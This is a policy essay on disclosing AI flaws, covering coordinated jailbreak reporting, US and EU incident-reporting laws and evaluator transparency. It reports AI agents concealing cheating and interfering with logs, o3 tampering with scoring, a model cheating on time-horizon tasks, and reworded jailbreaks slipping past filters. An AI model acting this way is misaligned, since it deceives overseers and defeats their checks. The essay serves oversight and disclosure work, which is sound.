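At a 2024 workshop, Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, described how uncertain AI disclosure was. As Stanford HAI reported, Carlini did not know whom to tell about a flaw in a model that many other companies had built into their own products. In March 2025, 34 authors proposed a solution in a paper called *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. Its lead authors summarised it in Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. It has three parts:

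- **A standard report.** The finder identifies the system, the time, the flaw, the steps to reproduce it and the policy it violates. Because models give different answers to the same prompt, the report should also state how often the bad output appears.
- **A reporting programme at each developer.** It would accept safety problems as well as security flaws, allow anonymous reports, and offer a safe harbour to researchers who follow its rules.
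- **A Disclosure Coordination Center.** This new body would pass each report to every affected company and set the delay before publication. It would also handle requests for more time.

The coordination centre is the most useful part for evaluators, because an outsider may not know which companies use a model or whom to contact there. In Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), Longpre complained that reports either disappear into a developer's inbox or are posted on social media to shame the developer, and that neither ensures the flaw is fixed.

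Developers have made only partial progress since then. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from any disclosure programmes they had. Google argues that jailbreaks need long-term work and directs people to the feedback buttons in its products, which don't let them describe a method. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI's safety address evidence of a jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply.

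The bounty programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic for jailbreaks involving chemical and biological weapons require participants to sign non-disclosure agreements with no end date, and Anthropic's covers even jailbreaks it has already fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also think it unclear whether participants may warn another developer whose model has the same weakness. Anthropic waits 30 or 45 days before disclosing flaws in other companies' software, so it is hard to see why it needs permanent silence about its own fixed flaws. It could reasonably ask participants never to publish the prompts or the dangerous answers, but let them say that the flaw existed.

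Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is much better because anyone can submit a finding without signing a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish after agreeing on timing with Anthropic. The programme does not pay for findings. An evaluator should insist on the same freedom to warn other developers in any contract it signs. Otherwise, a client could prevent it from protecting other developers' users.

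*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by developers, security agencies and incident databases. Only three accepted anonymous reports, and the forms ranged from 7 to 53 fields. It found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. The Frontier Model Forum has arranged for its members to exchange such information, but how much they do so is not public.

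The same team built a tool, also named FLARE-AI, that turns one set of answers into a report for many recipients. It requires only six answers, and the finder chooses who receives the report. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) announced the public demo on July 1, when the tool could deliver reports to only a few organisations. Nobody has yet measured whether it speeds up repairs. It already gives evaluators a good template, but they should choose recipients carefully. A working jailbreak sent to a dozen organisations could leak from any of them, and an incident database does not need the method before the developers have fixed the flaw.

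### A timeline for a bypass that affects three developers

In this invented case, an evaluator finds one technique that gets past the safeguards of models from developers A, B and C. No contract stops the evaluator from contacting all three. It sets a 45-day deadline because the models run on the developers' own servers.

| Date in 2027 | What happens |
|---|---|
| March 1 (day 0) | The evaluator sends each developer a short report with a publication date of April 15. It offers the full method to anyone who can receive it securely. |
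| March 3 | A and B reply and get the method. C's address returns an automated message. |
| March 8 (day 7) | The evaluator announces that it has reported a safeguard flaw to A, B and C, and gives the dates. It does not mention the technique or the dangerous subject involved. Staff also try C's security team, its lawyers and any employees they know. |
| March 15 (day 14) | C still has not replied. The evaluator asks CERT/CC to contact C, and asks A and B to try their own contacts there. |
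| March 19 | A turns on a new filter, but the evaluator finds that a reworded version gets through. |
| March 29 | A's second filter also stops the variants. B explains why it needs more time, and the evaluator gives it until April 29. |
| April 15 (day 45) | The evaluator announces that A has fixed the flaw, B is still working on it and C never replied. |
| April 29 (day 59) | B's fix passes the evaluator's tests. The evaluator publishes a general account of the flaw but keeps the working prompts private, because they still work on C's model. |

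The drawback of the March 8 announcement is that people start looking for a secret once they know it exists, as Kaminsky learned. But most experts already assume that every model has jailbreaks, so they learn little from the names of three developers as long as the evaluator leaves out the subject. The benefit is that C cannot later say that nobody warned it, and other developers can ask whether their models have the same problem.

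A security firm like RCE Security would have published everything about C's flaw on day 14. That can make sense for ordinary software, because its users can switch the product off. The possible victims of a chemical weapon can't protect themselves that way, and publishing the method to punish C would put them in more danger. The evaluator should publicly name C but disclose nothing more, except in any report it makes to the authorities.

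Naming C may not be enough to make it act. Arora and colleagues studied the disclosure of flaws, so their result doesn't show that a company will hurry when the finder publishes only its name. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that some developers ignore reports to avoid creating a record that could be used against them in court, and C may have the same reason to stay silent. The threat of embarrassment and questions from customers is weaker than the threat of full publication, but it is the strongest an evaluator can responsibly make while the method still works.

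### If someone is already using the bypass

Now suppose that on March 10, developer A searches its logs and finds that criminals have been using the technique to plan attacks on two hospitals' computers. The evaluator should replace the April deadline with a seven-day deadline, ending on March 17.

A should warn the hospitals that day, without waiting for a fix. The evaluator should tell B and C what A found, and B should search its own logs. A and B should immediately turn on a crude block, even if it rejects many harmless requests, and refine it later. Anthropic has promised to start on emergency measures as soon as it confirms the most severe kind of jailbreak, and is setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. If C still doesn't answer, the evaluator should tell CERT/CC about the attacks, because CERT/CC can publish early when there is evidence of exploitation.

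By March 17, the evaluator should announce that people are misusing the models and say which developers have acted. It should still withhold the method, because the criminals who found it may be a small group and publication would give it to everyone else. If the method is already circulating widely, the evaluator should send it to every developer whose model might be vulnerable, including any it has not tested, because keeping it from them no longer protects anyone.

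## When a finding should go to a regulator

Coordinated disclosure depends on the developer acting on the flaw. If the developer refuses, and the danger is severe and imminent, the evaluator should tell a government body that can act or warn the people at risk. The frontier AI laws of California, New York and the EU require developers, not evaluators, to report. These laws also mostly apply after harm has occurred, while an evaluator's most alarming finding usually concerns harm that has not happened yet.

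### What developers have to report

California's law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), applies to "frontier developers", companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Under SB 53, as most people call it, four kinds of event count as a critical safety incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury
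- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

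Only SB 53's deception clause can apply before anyone has suffered harm, and it excludes evaluations designed to bring out the deception. If an evaluator finds that an unreleased model could shut down a power grid, the law does not require anyone to report an incident.

The Hugging Face break-in shows how uncertain the definition is. Nobody died, so the deception clause is the most likely to apply. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, told senators the agents spent days trying to conceal their cheating and tried to interfere with logs. The benchmark tested hacking rather than deception, so the exclusion for deception tests may not help OpenAI. But OpenAI could argue that the episode did not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

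The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that New York and California define catastrophic risk identically. New York's deadline for reporting incidents is much shorter. Illinois has also legislated on incident reporting, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes.

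The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". These include deaths; serious harm to health, property or the environment; irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The EU's code of practice sets fixed deadlines for these reports for the companies that have signed it.

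| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 1, 2027 | Since August 2025 |
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Serious incident that the model caused or probably caused |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
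| Usual deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority such as the police | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority such as the police | No separate deadline |
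| Who has the duty | The developer | The developer | The developer |

California can fine the large developers up to $1 million per violation. New York can seek up to $3 million after a first offence, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*.

An evaluator can influence when these deadlines begin. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, the 72 hours start when the developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. A dated letter from an evaluator, explaining what happened and why it seems to qualify, could supply those facts. The developer would then find it hard to claim three weeks later that it was still investigating. After any real incident, the evaluator should send such a letter the same day and ask the developer to confirm when it has reported.

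An evaluator may never find out what happened after reporting a finding. California exempts incident reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027. CNAS (2026) warned after the Hugging Face break-in that incidents the labs identify may not always reach the authorities or the public. Senator Andy Kim expressed a similar worry at the Senate hearing about how many incidents policymakers never hear of.

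### Whether the law protects an evaluator who reports

SB 53 bars a frontier developer from using a contract to stop a "covered employee" from reporting to the state attorney general or a federal authority, and from retaliating against one who does. The protection applies if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. This is a much better test than the one for incidents because it covers harm that hasn't happened yet.

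SB 53 defines a covered employee as "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The definition does not specify the employer, and it fairly describes the work of many METR and Apollo staff, so a lawyer could argue that it includes them. But SB 53 also requires developers to tell all covered employees about their rights, either by posting a notice in the workplace or by writing to them at least once a year, which suggests that the legislature meant developers' own staff. SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, expressly covered contractors and unpaid advisers. Evaluators should assume that SB 53 does not protect their staff.

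California's general whistleblower law may protect an evaluator's employee, but mainly from retaliation by their own employer. It would not stop a developer from ending the evaluator's access, which is a more likely form of retaliation. New York's final Act has no section on whistleblowers. The state's general labour law protects individual contractors who report a substantial danger to public health or safety, so it might cover a freelance tester, but it was not written for organisations like METR.

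European law is more generous. The EU's whistleblower directive covers people who work for contractors and suppliers, as well as organisations connected with those people, and it treats cancelling a contract early as retaliation. A person does not violate a confidentiality agreement by making a report they reasonably believe is necessary to reveal a breach. Since August 2026 the directive has covered breaches of the AI Act. The Act requires providers of the most capable models to mitigate systemic risks, so releasing a model despite a severe and credible warning could be a breach. It is less certain that the directive would help an American evaluator testing an American model in California.

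American law has no simple rule on whether a confidentiality agreement can block a report to the authorities. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 shields individuals from trade-secret claims when they tell an official, in confidence, about a suspected violation of law. The developer can still sue for breach of contract, and the Act does not cover reports about a release that is dangerous but legal. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce agreements that would conceal a crime or a public danger, but an evaluator would not know whether a court would do so until after it had been sued.

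The evaluator should therefore settle the matter in its contract, with a clause such as this:

> Nothing in this agreement prevents the evaluator or its staff from telling a public authority, in confidence, about a serious danger to life, health or essential services, or from answering that authority's questions. The evaluator will tell the developer first unless the delay would add to the danger. The developer will not end or reduce the evaluator's access because of a report made in good faith.

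A developer worried about its secrets can ask for limits on the technical detail in a report to a regulator. If the developer will not allow any report, the evaluator should decline the work, since accepting would mean agreeing in advance to keep quiet about a danger to the public.

### Auditors who have to report to the authorities

Financial auditors also owe their clients confidentiality, yet American and British law both require them to break it in some circumstances. Congress created the American duty in 1995, as Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act. It works in stages:

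1. An auditor who finds signs of an illegal act works out whether one probably occurred. If so, the auditor tells management and makes sure that the board's audit committee knows, unless the matter is clearly trivial.
2. The auditor reports formally to the full board if the act materially affects the accounts, the company has not taken timely and appropriate action, and the failure is serious enough to justify resigning or departing from a standard audit opinion.
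3. The company has one business day to notify the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and to send the auditor a copy of the notice.
4. If the copy does not arrive, the auditor has one more business day to give its report to the SEC, whether or not it also resigns.

Investors cannot sue the auditor over what it states in such a report. Without this protection, an auditor who feared a lawsuit would look for reasons to stay silent.

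Auditors have rarely reported their findings to the SEC. The Government Accountability Office counted 29 such reports from January 1996 to May 2003. Auditors examined the accounts of thousands of public companies each year in that period, which included the frauds at Enron and WorldCom.

One explanation is that the threat works, because a board that knows its auditor must go to the SEC will usually deal with the problem first. Another is that auditors can easily avoid the duty by deciding that an illegal act was not "likely" or that the company's response was good enough. Both are probably partly right, and the count is not enough to tell them apart. It does suggest that a similar duty on AI evaluators would not flood a regulator with reports, but also that it can't be relied on to catch most of the worst cases.

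Britain adopted a broader rule for banks after regulators shut the Bank of Credit and Commerce International in 1991 over a huge fraud. Bank auditors already had the right to warn the supervisor. An inquiry led by Lord Justice Bingham recommended making this a duty, and the government did so in 1994. Under the current rules, which date from 2001, an auditor must tell the regulators if it reasonably believes a bank may have broken a requirement in a way that matters to them, may no longer meet the conditions for its licence, or may not survive. The auditor does not have to wait for the board, and under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 it breaches no duty to the client if it passes on relevant information in good faith.

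Even this rule did not ensure that bank auditors and regulators talked to each other. In 2011, a House of Lords committee found that they had met too seldom before the financial crisis, and called this a "dereliction of duty" by both. An evaluator should get to know the officials it might have to call, because they can easily ignore a warning from someone they don't know.

AI developers have already accepted part of the American arrangement. On September 29, 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and other companies signed a White House accord under which external auditors or evaluators assess a developer's controls and an independent committee of the board receives their reports. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and creates no regulatory requirements. Evaluators can take a finding above management to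 the committee, but the accord provides no next step if the committee does nothing.

### The case for a duty on evaluators

The argument for requiring AI evaluators to report rests on five premises, and they are not equally strong.

1. *Some findings concern dangers to people who have no say in the release.* This is plainly true. A water company's customers cannot choose whether a developer releases a model that can attack the company.
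2. *The evaluator may be the only outsider who knows.* This is often true before a release, when nobody else has access to the model. It is less true when a government institute is testing the same model.
3. *The developer has reasons to play down the finding.* A delay can cost a lot of money and let a competitor release first. The developer may also be right, since it knows its model better than the evaluator does.
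4. *An authority could do something useful with the report.* This is the weakest premise, at least in the United States.
5. *Evaluators will not report often enough if they are merely allowed to.* An evaluator that depends on developers for access risks its future by reporting one of them. If every evaluator has the same duty, a developer cannot avoid it by hiring a more discreet one.

The evidence on the fourth premise is mixed. After the Hugging Face break-in, two experts complained in a Common Dreams article that no American agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate. The only outsiders who had examined the incident did so with OpenAI's consent. Even a government evaluator can lack authority. When the UK AI Security Institute found a way past GPT-5.5's safeguards in April 2026, OpenAI reported that it had fixed the problem, then released the model even though the institute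 could not properly test the final version. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) objected that the public had only the company's word that the fix worked.

The order that took Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026 shows that the American government can act fast on a report of a jailbreak. It also shows the risk of reporting, since the jailbreak turned out to matter much less than the response implied. Officials may overreact to a report that doesn't explain the limits of its findings.

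The main objection to a duty to report is that developers would share less. This objection is stronger for AI than for accounting. A public company must be audited, so it cannot escape Section 10A by dismissing all its auditors. Most AI developers can still choose whether to invite an evaluator, although Illinois's audit law will change that for some of them. METR has admitted that it worries about discouraging invitations, and a duty to report could make developers even warier. If developers responded by testing only in-house, the public would learn less than it does now.

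The usual reply is to limit the duty to dangers that are severe, imminent and unaddressed. Most findings would never qualify, so developers could discuss ordinary flaws as freely as before. A developer could also prevent a report by addressing the concern, whether by delaying the release, adding a safeguard that works, or showing that the evaluator is mistaken. It would lose only the option of releasing in secret despite a serious warning, which the public has no interest in protecting.

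This reply is mostly convincing, but a developer could still schedule outside tests for after the release, or keep evaluators away from the most dangerous subjects. A legal duty to report should therefore come with a legal right of access, so that developers cannot avoid the duty by refusing access. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Apollo Research's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, asked Congress at the Senate hearing to require employee-level access for qualified independent researchers. A duty to report would fit naturally in such a law.

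Until then, evaluators should commit themselves to reporting any danger that meets the three conditions. Each could do this by publishing a policy and putting a matching clause in every contract. Developers would know the rule before sharing anything, and an evaluator that had publicly promised to report would find it harder to talk itself out of doing so.

### Who could receive a report now

Several bodies could receive a report today, but the ones that understand AI models best tend to have the least power over developers.

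| Recipient | What it could do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Test the model and advise the rest of the government | No power to stop a release |
| US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Warn the operators of power, water and other essential services | Deals mainly with threats to infrastructure |
| California Office of Emergency Services | Pass a report to the governor, the legislature or federal agencies | Receives reports of incidents, so a dangerous capability alone does not fit |
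| California attorney general | Sue a large developer for misleading the public about catastrophic risk | Far too slow to affect a release |
| New York's new office | Pass reports to the state attorney general and, from January 2027, enforce deadlines | New and thinly staffed |
| EU AI Office | Demand information, and require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model | Only covers the EU market, and needs time |
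| UK AI Security Institute | Test the model and brief ministers | No power to stop a release |

CAISI is the best first choice for an American model because its staff already test frontier models and can judge whether a finding is credible, but its position is informal. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026, but the government had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A bill described on Rep. Ted Lieu's website would let federal authorities halt a model.

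Of the American bodies, only California's Office of Emergency Services has a channel for AI incidents that a statute expressly opens to the public. The office must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from anyone else. An evaluator that has seen a real incident should use the channel even if it believes the developer has also reported it, since a second account could expose omissions in the first.

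A finding concerns the attorney general if the developer's public statements contradict it. SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that was warned of a danger in writing will find it harder to defend a system card that omits it.

New York's office, known as DIGIT, opened registration for large developers in November 2026, and the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the Act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). But the office had made its first full-time hire only that September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). DIGIT can consider additional reporting requirements (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429*, 2026).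 It could use that power to ask developers to report any severe warning from an outside evaluator that the developers have decided not to act on. A regulator would then receive such warnings without the evaluator breaching its contract.

A state that receives a report may not share it with other states. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential AI reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. Until they do, an evaluator should send its report to every government body that needs it.

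Evaluators can also take findings to Congress. On September 30, 2026, Painter testified about AI agent incidents to a Senate homeland security subcommittee, and METR published the written version as *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026). *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* reports that Painter called for developers to disclose more about capabilities and incidents (Krishnan, 2026). The hearing took place more than two months after the break-in, and METR had already published its findings. Testimony is therefore a good way to tell lawmakers about a pattern, but it is too slow to help in an emergency.

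A congressional committee can help when a contract restricts what an evaluator may disclose. A private confidentiality agreement does not excuse a witness from a congressional subpoena, so an evaluator that cannot speak voluntarily can tell a committee that it would comply with one. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security & Governmental Affairs also has an online contact page for whistleblowers. An evaluator should get legal advice before using either route, because even telling a committee what to ask for could breach the agreement.

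### Two days before a release

In a hypothetical case, a developer plans to release a model in two days. An evaluator finds that the model, with its public safeguards on, took control of a simulated water-treatment plant in seven of ten runs. The developer replies that the simulation is too easy.

The developer has a point. At the Senate hearing, a witness from the security company Dragos described an AI-assisted attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, that failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. But according to Liu, the same witness warned that many small and midsize American utilities lack the staff and money to monitor their networks. The quickest way to proceed is to rerun the test with the protections the developer considers realistic.

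| Time | Before release | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 10:00 | 48 hours | The evaluator phones the developer's head of safety. A colleague who did not run the test checks the logs. |
| Tuesday 14:00 | 44 hours | The evaluator sends a written finding with its limits. It asks the developer to delay the release or block this use, and to reply by 20:00. |
| Tuesday 20:00 | 38 hours | The developer disagrees. The two sides write down what result would change each side's mind, and rerun the test overnight on a better-protected plant. |
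| Wednesday 8:00 | 26 hours | The model still succeeds in four runs out of ten. The evaluator writes to the chief executive and the board's safety committee, and asks for a decision by 14:00. |
| Wednesday 14:00 | 20 hours | The committee backs the release. The evaluator tells the developer that it will report at 16:00 and what would make a report unnecessary. |
| Wednesday 16:00 | 18 hours | The evaluator reports to CAISI and CISA, and to the EU AI Office if the release includes Europe. |

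Section 10A allows one business day for each of its last two steps, which would be too slow here. The schedule gives the board only six hours, but the developer chose the release date and can move it.

The report should fit on one page and include the model's name and release time, the results of both tests, the evaluator's confidence in them, and the developer's objection in the developer's own words. The evaluator should also request something specific, such as a warning to water utilities and a week's delay while CAISI repeats the test. Officials who receive an alarm without a specific request might do nothing or ban the model altogether. The report should leave out the prompts and the steps of the attack, which the evaluator can show to CAISI's testers in person.

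Eighteen hours is probably too short for anyone to stop the release, but CISA could still tell utilities what to check, and a call from CAISI might persuade the developer to wait. The developer may well refuse to hire the evaluator again, and the evaluator would then lose the chance to catch other dangers later. But an evaluator that would never report anything offers the public little protection.

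Small changes in the facts would alter the schedule:

- If the model had failed every run on the better-protected plant, the evaluator should not report. It should record both results and the disagreement in its findings.
- If the developer had postponed the release or added a filter that passed the test, the danger would no longer be unaddressed, and the evaluator could return to ordinary coordinated disclosure.
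- If the release had been a month away, each step could take days, and CAISI could have repeated the test before the board decided.
- If the developer's own staff were already using the model with access to outside networks, the evaluator should count from that use, because the danger would not begin with the release.
- If someone were already attacking a real plant, the evaluator should call CISA and the plant at once, and tell the developer at the same time.

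## What to tell the public, and in how much detail

Most evaluations end in a public report rather than a call to a regulator. In that report, the evaluator should disclose almost everything about how it did the work, because those facts rarely help an attacker and readers need them to judge the conclusions. It should be more careful with the findings, since some of the details could help someone cause harm.

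### What a report should reveal about its own making

METR's test of OpenAI's o3 model in April 2025 is a useful early example. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR as saying it did the evaluation "in a relatively short time". METR also used only simple agent scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps), and it expected that more effort would produce higher scores. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) adds that METR's work lasted 15 days, covered earlier checkpoints of the models, and drew on only some of OpenAI's internal results. OpenAI's summary did not mention that METR thought the time was short.

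These limits affect how much the findings are worth. METR caught o3 trying to cheat in about 1% of its task attempts. On one task, speeding up a program, o3 tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs. METR noticed no sign that o3 was deliberately underperforming, but the model's outputs would not necessarily have revealed it, so a reader who knows how little METR could see will be only weakly reassured.

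A public report should state the following near the top:

- Who paid, and what else the evaluator received, including free credits. Readers need this to judge whether the evaluator had a reason to please the developer.
- Which version of the model the evaluator tested, with which safeguards, and what internal information it saw. Results from an early checkpoint may not hold for the released model.
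- How long the evaluator had, and when it did the work. A short test is more likely to miss a dangerous ability, and an old one may describe a model that the developer has since changed.
- What the evaluator did not examine, and who decided that. Otherwise readers may assume that it looked at a risk and found nothing.
- Which of the developer's statements the evaluator took on trust. A conclusion that rests on them is only as reliable as they are.
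- Who reviewed the draft, what power they had over it, and whether any conclusion changed.
- Which results are missing, including tests that failed, tests that the evaluator abandoned, and anything the developer removed.

METR handled two of these items well in its November 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It listed the risks it had not assessed, including misuse and persuasion. It also explained why it had dropped sabotage inside the developer, which it had covered for GPT-5. METR had found it hard to decide what to include and thought a convincing assessment might need much closer collaboration. The report also has a table of OpenAI's assurances, including one that OpenAI knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's core results. METR stated that it had not verified the assurances and was assuming they were true.

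By 2026, METR was putting much of this information in its shorter summaries too. In its September summary on Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) disclosed that it was unpaid, had API access for 10 business days, and used five tasks. It examined whether the model would dramatically speed up Anthropic's research, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. It did not check whether Anthropic had complied with its own risk thresholds or assess the model's alignment. Disclosure has improved more than access, since 10 business days is no more time than METR had with o3 and half the minimum that Charnock and colleagues proposed.

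The Opus 5.5 summary is less informative about the review of the draft. METR wrote the first version, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text for Anthropic's system card. METR (2026) described the same arrangement in November for Claude Mythos 5.2. Neither note explains what Anthropic changed. But in the October review of Anthropic's risk report, Jurkovic and colleagues stated that none of their conclusions had changed during the company's review, and they described the minor edits they had made. Every report that a developer has reviewed should include such a statement, which takes a sentence or two.

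The Mythos 5.2 summary shows why dates are useful. METR published it on November 9, but its observations date from September 23. Between those dates, METR published its assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was moving, which drew on much more internal information. The summary directs readers to that assessment and gives that assessment's label for the same model, "Model 3 Early". Without these details, readers could easily mistake a seven-week-old view for METR's latest.

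All of this can fit into a paragraph. An invented evaluator might write:

> We tested an early version of Model X for ten business days in March 2027, with its misuse filters on. The developer gave us $50,000 in credits and no other payment. We tested only hacking skill. We relied on the developer's statement that the released version is no more capable than the one we tested. The developer read our draft and corrected two errors, which did not change our conclusions. We planned eight tests and report six, because the other two broke down.

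### How missing reports mislead

Readers can get the wrong impression even if every published report is accurate. For example, evaluators might test 20 models in a year, and developers might let them publish all the favourable reports but block most of the unfavourable ones.

| Result | Tests done | Reports published |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 12 | 12 |
| Serious concern | 8 | 2 |
| Total | 20 | 14 |

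Someone who reads all 14 reports will find a serious concern in two of them (14%), but the true figure is 8 out of 20 (40%). The reports contain no false statements, and more careful testing would not correct the reader's impression.

A developer can keep unfavorable results from being published even without a veto, by ending the engagement when early results look bad. An evaluator can also withhold them on its own, by deciding that an unfavorable result is too preliminary to publish when it would have published an equally preliminary good one.

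METR's pilot Frontier Risk Report shows how the problem can arise from good intentions. METR disclosed that it had offered the participating companies a "silent exit option" and had left out some unflattering claims. The option's name suggests that a company could have dropped out without the public learning it had taken part. That may have been a sensible way to get four competitors to join an experiment, but the published report could have looked the same if a fifth company had joined and then left after seeing a bad result.

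Unfavourable findings sometimes become public, as METR's criticisms of Anthropic show. But nobody can count the critical reports that developers have blocked, because blocked reports usually leave no public record.

A public register of engagements would help. The evaluator would add an entry when it signs a contract, giving the developer, the subject and the expected report date, and update it when the work ends. METR already lists its published model evaluations and marks 12 of the 15 entries as partnerships with developers, but that list leaves out any engagement that had no published report. In the invented year, a register would show 20 tests and 14 reports. Journalists could then ask about the other six. A developer would also gain less by blocking a report, because the gap would look suspicious. Leading medical journals adopted a similar rule for clinical trials in 2005.

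Developers may object that a register entry could reveal an unreleased model. The evaluator could list the work under a number at first and add the developer's name when the model comes out, or after six months if it is still unreleased. Some reports will be missing for innocent reasons, such as a cancelled model, so the register should give the reason each one is missing.

Selective reporting can also happen within a single report. METR often measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete half the time. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected cheating more often than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic setup. Counting the cheating attempts as failures gave a time horizon of about 11 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. METR published all three figures and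 warned that none was a robust measurement. If it had published only the first, the report would have been accurate, but readers would not have known how much the figure depended on how METR counted cheating. An evaluator should either choose its method before seeing the results or publish the result of every reasonable method.

### The case for and against full detail

The best argument for releasing everything is that evaluators make mistakes that others could find. When METR examined failed runs by an early version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it found seven problematic tasks in its own test. Removing them raised the estimate of the model's time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. This did not change METR's conclusion, but an outsider with the tasks and transcripts might have found a mistake that would have changed it.

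Detailed evidence also puts more pressure on developers, who can easily dismiss a vague warning. Software vendors seem to fix flaws sooner when the public knows about them, although this evidence comes from ordinary software bugs. Cotra adds that the field cannot develop safety standards if it relies on "opaque judgment". Other researchers need to know why an evaluator thought a risk was low before they can decide whether the same reasoning applies to the next model.

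The main argument against publishing full detail is that attackers read reports too. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the AAIMES Network of government AI testing bodies, warns that publishing everything about a jailbreak test would amount to giving the public a step-by-step playbook. It also recommends withholding test questions on subjects such as weapons and cyberattacks.

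Harmless questions can also be worth keeping private. Once they are public, developers may train later models on them, deliberately or by accident, and a high score is then weak evidence of how the model would handle a new problem. The AAIMES Network thinks evaluators have to withhold a large part of a test to reduce this problem substantially, because developers can use the published part to generate similar training material.

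Readers and attackers usually need different details. To judge a result, a reader needs to know how many times the evaluator ran the test, how it scored the answers, what it compared them with and how large the margin of error is. For example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly might score from 74% to 89% on similar questions, so a rival's score of 87% does not prove the rival is better. An attacker has little use for any of this and wants the working prompt. The network therefore suggests that evaluators describe how they built and checked a dangerous set of questions, and perhaps include harmless made-up examples. It is much harder to separate what readers need from what attackers want when the dangerous method is itself the discovery.

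### The dispute over the H5N1 flu papers

Biologists faced that problem in 2011. Two research groups funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had changed the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to study human flu. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam had submitted a paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin one to *Nature*. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the American government, had to consider whether the papers were too dangerous to publish.

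The board spent five and a half weeks on the question, exchanging hundreds of emails and holding more than 24 hours of conference calls, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*. On November 21, 2011, it recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but restrict who could see the methods and data. Its members feared bioterrorism and an accidental release of the viruses, as CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* explains. The NIH agreed with the nonbinding recommendation.

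The journals held the papers back. They would accept redaction only if the government created a way to get the missing details to scientists who needed them, according to Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*. Kawaoka argued for sharing the results because of their value to public health. In February 2012, the World Health Organization advised full publication of both papers.

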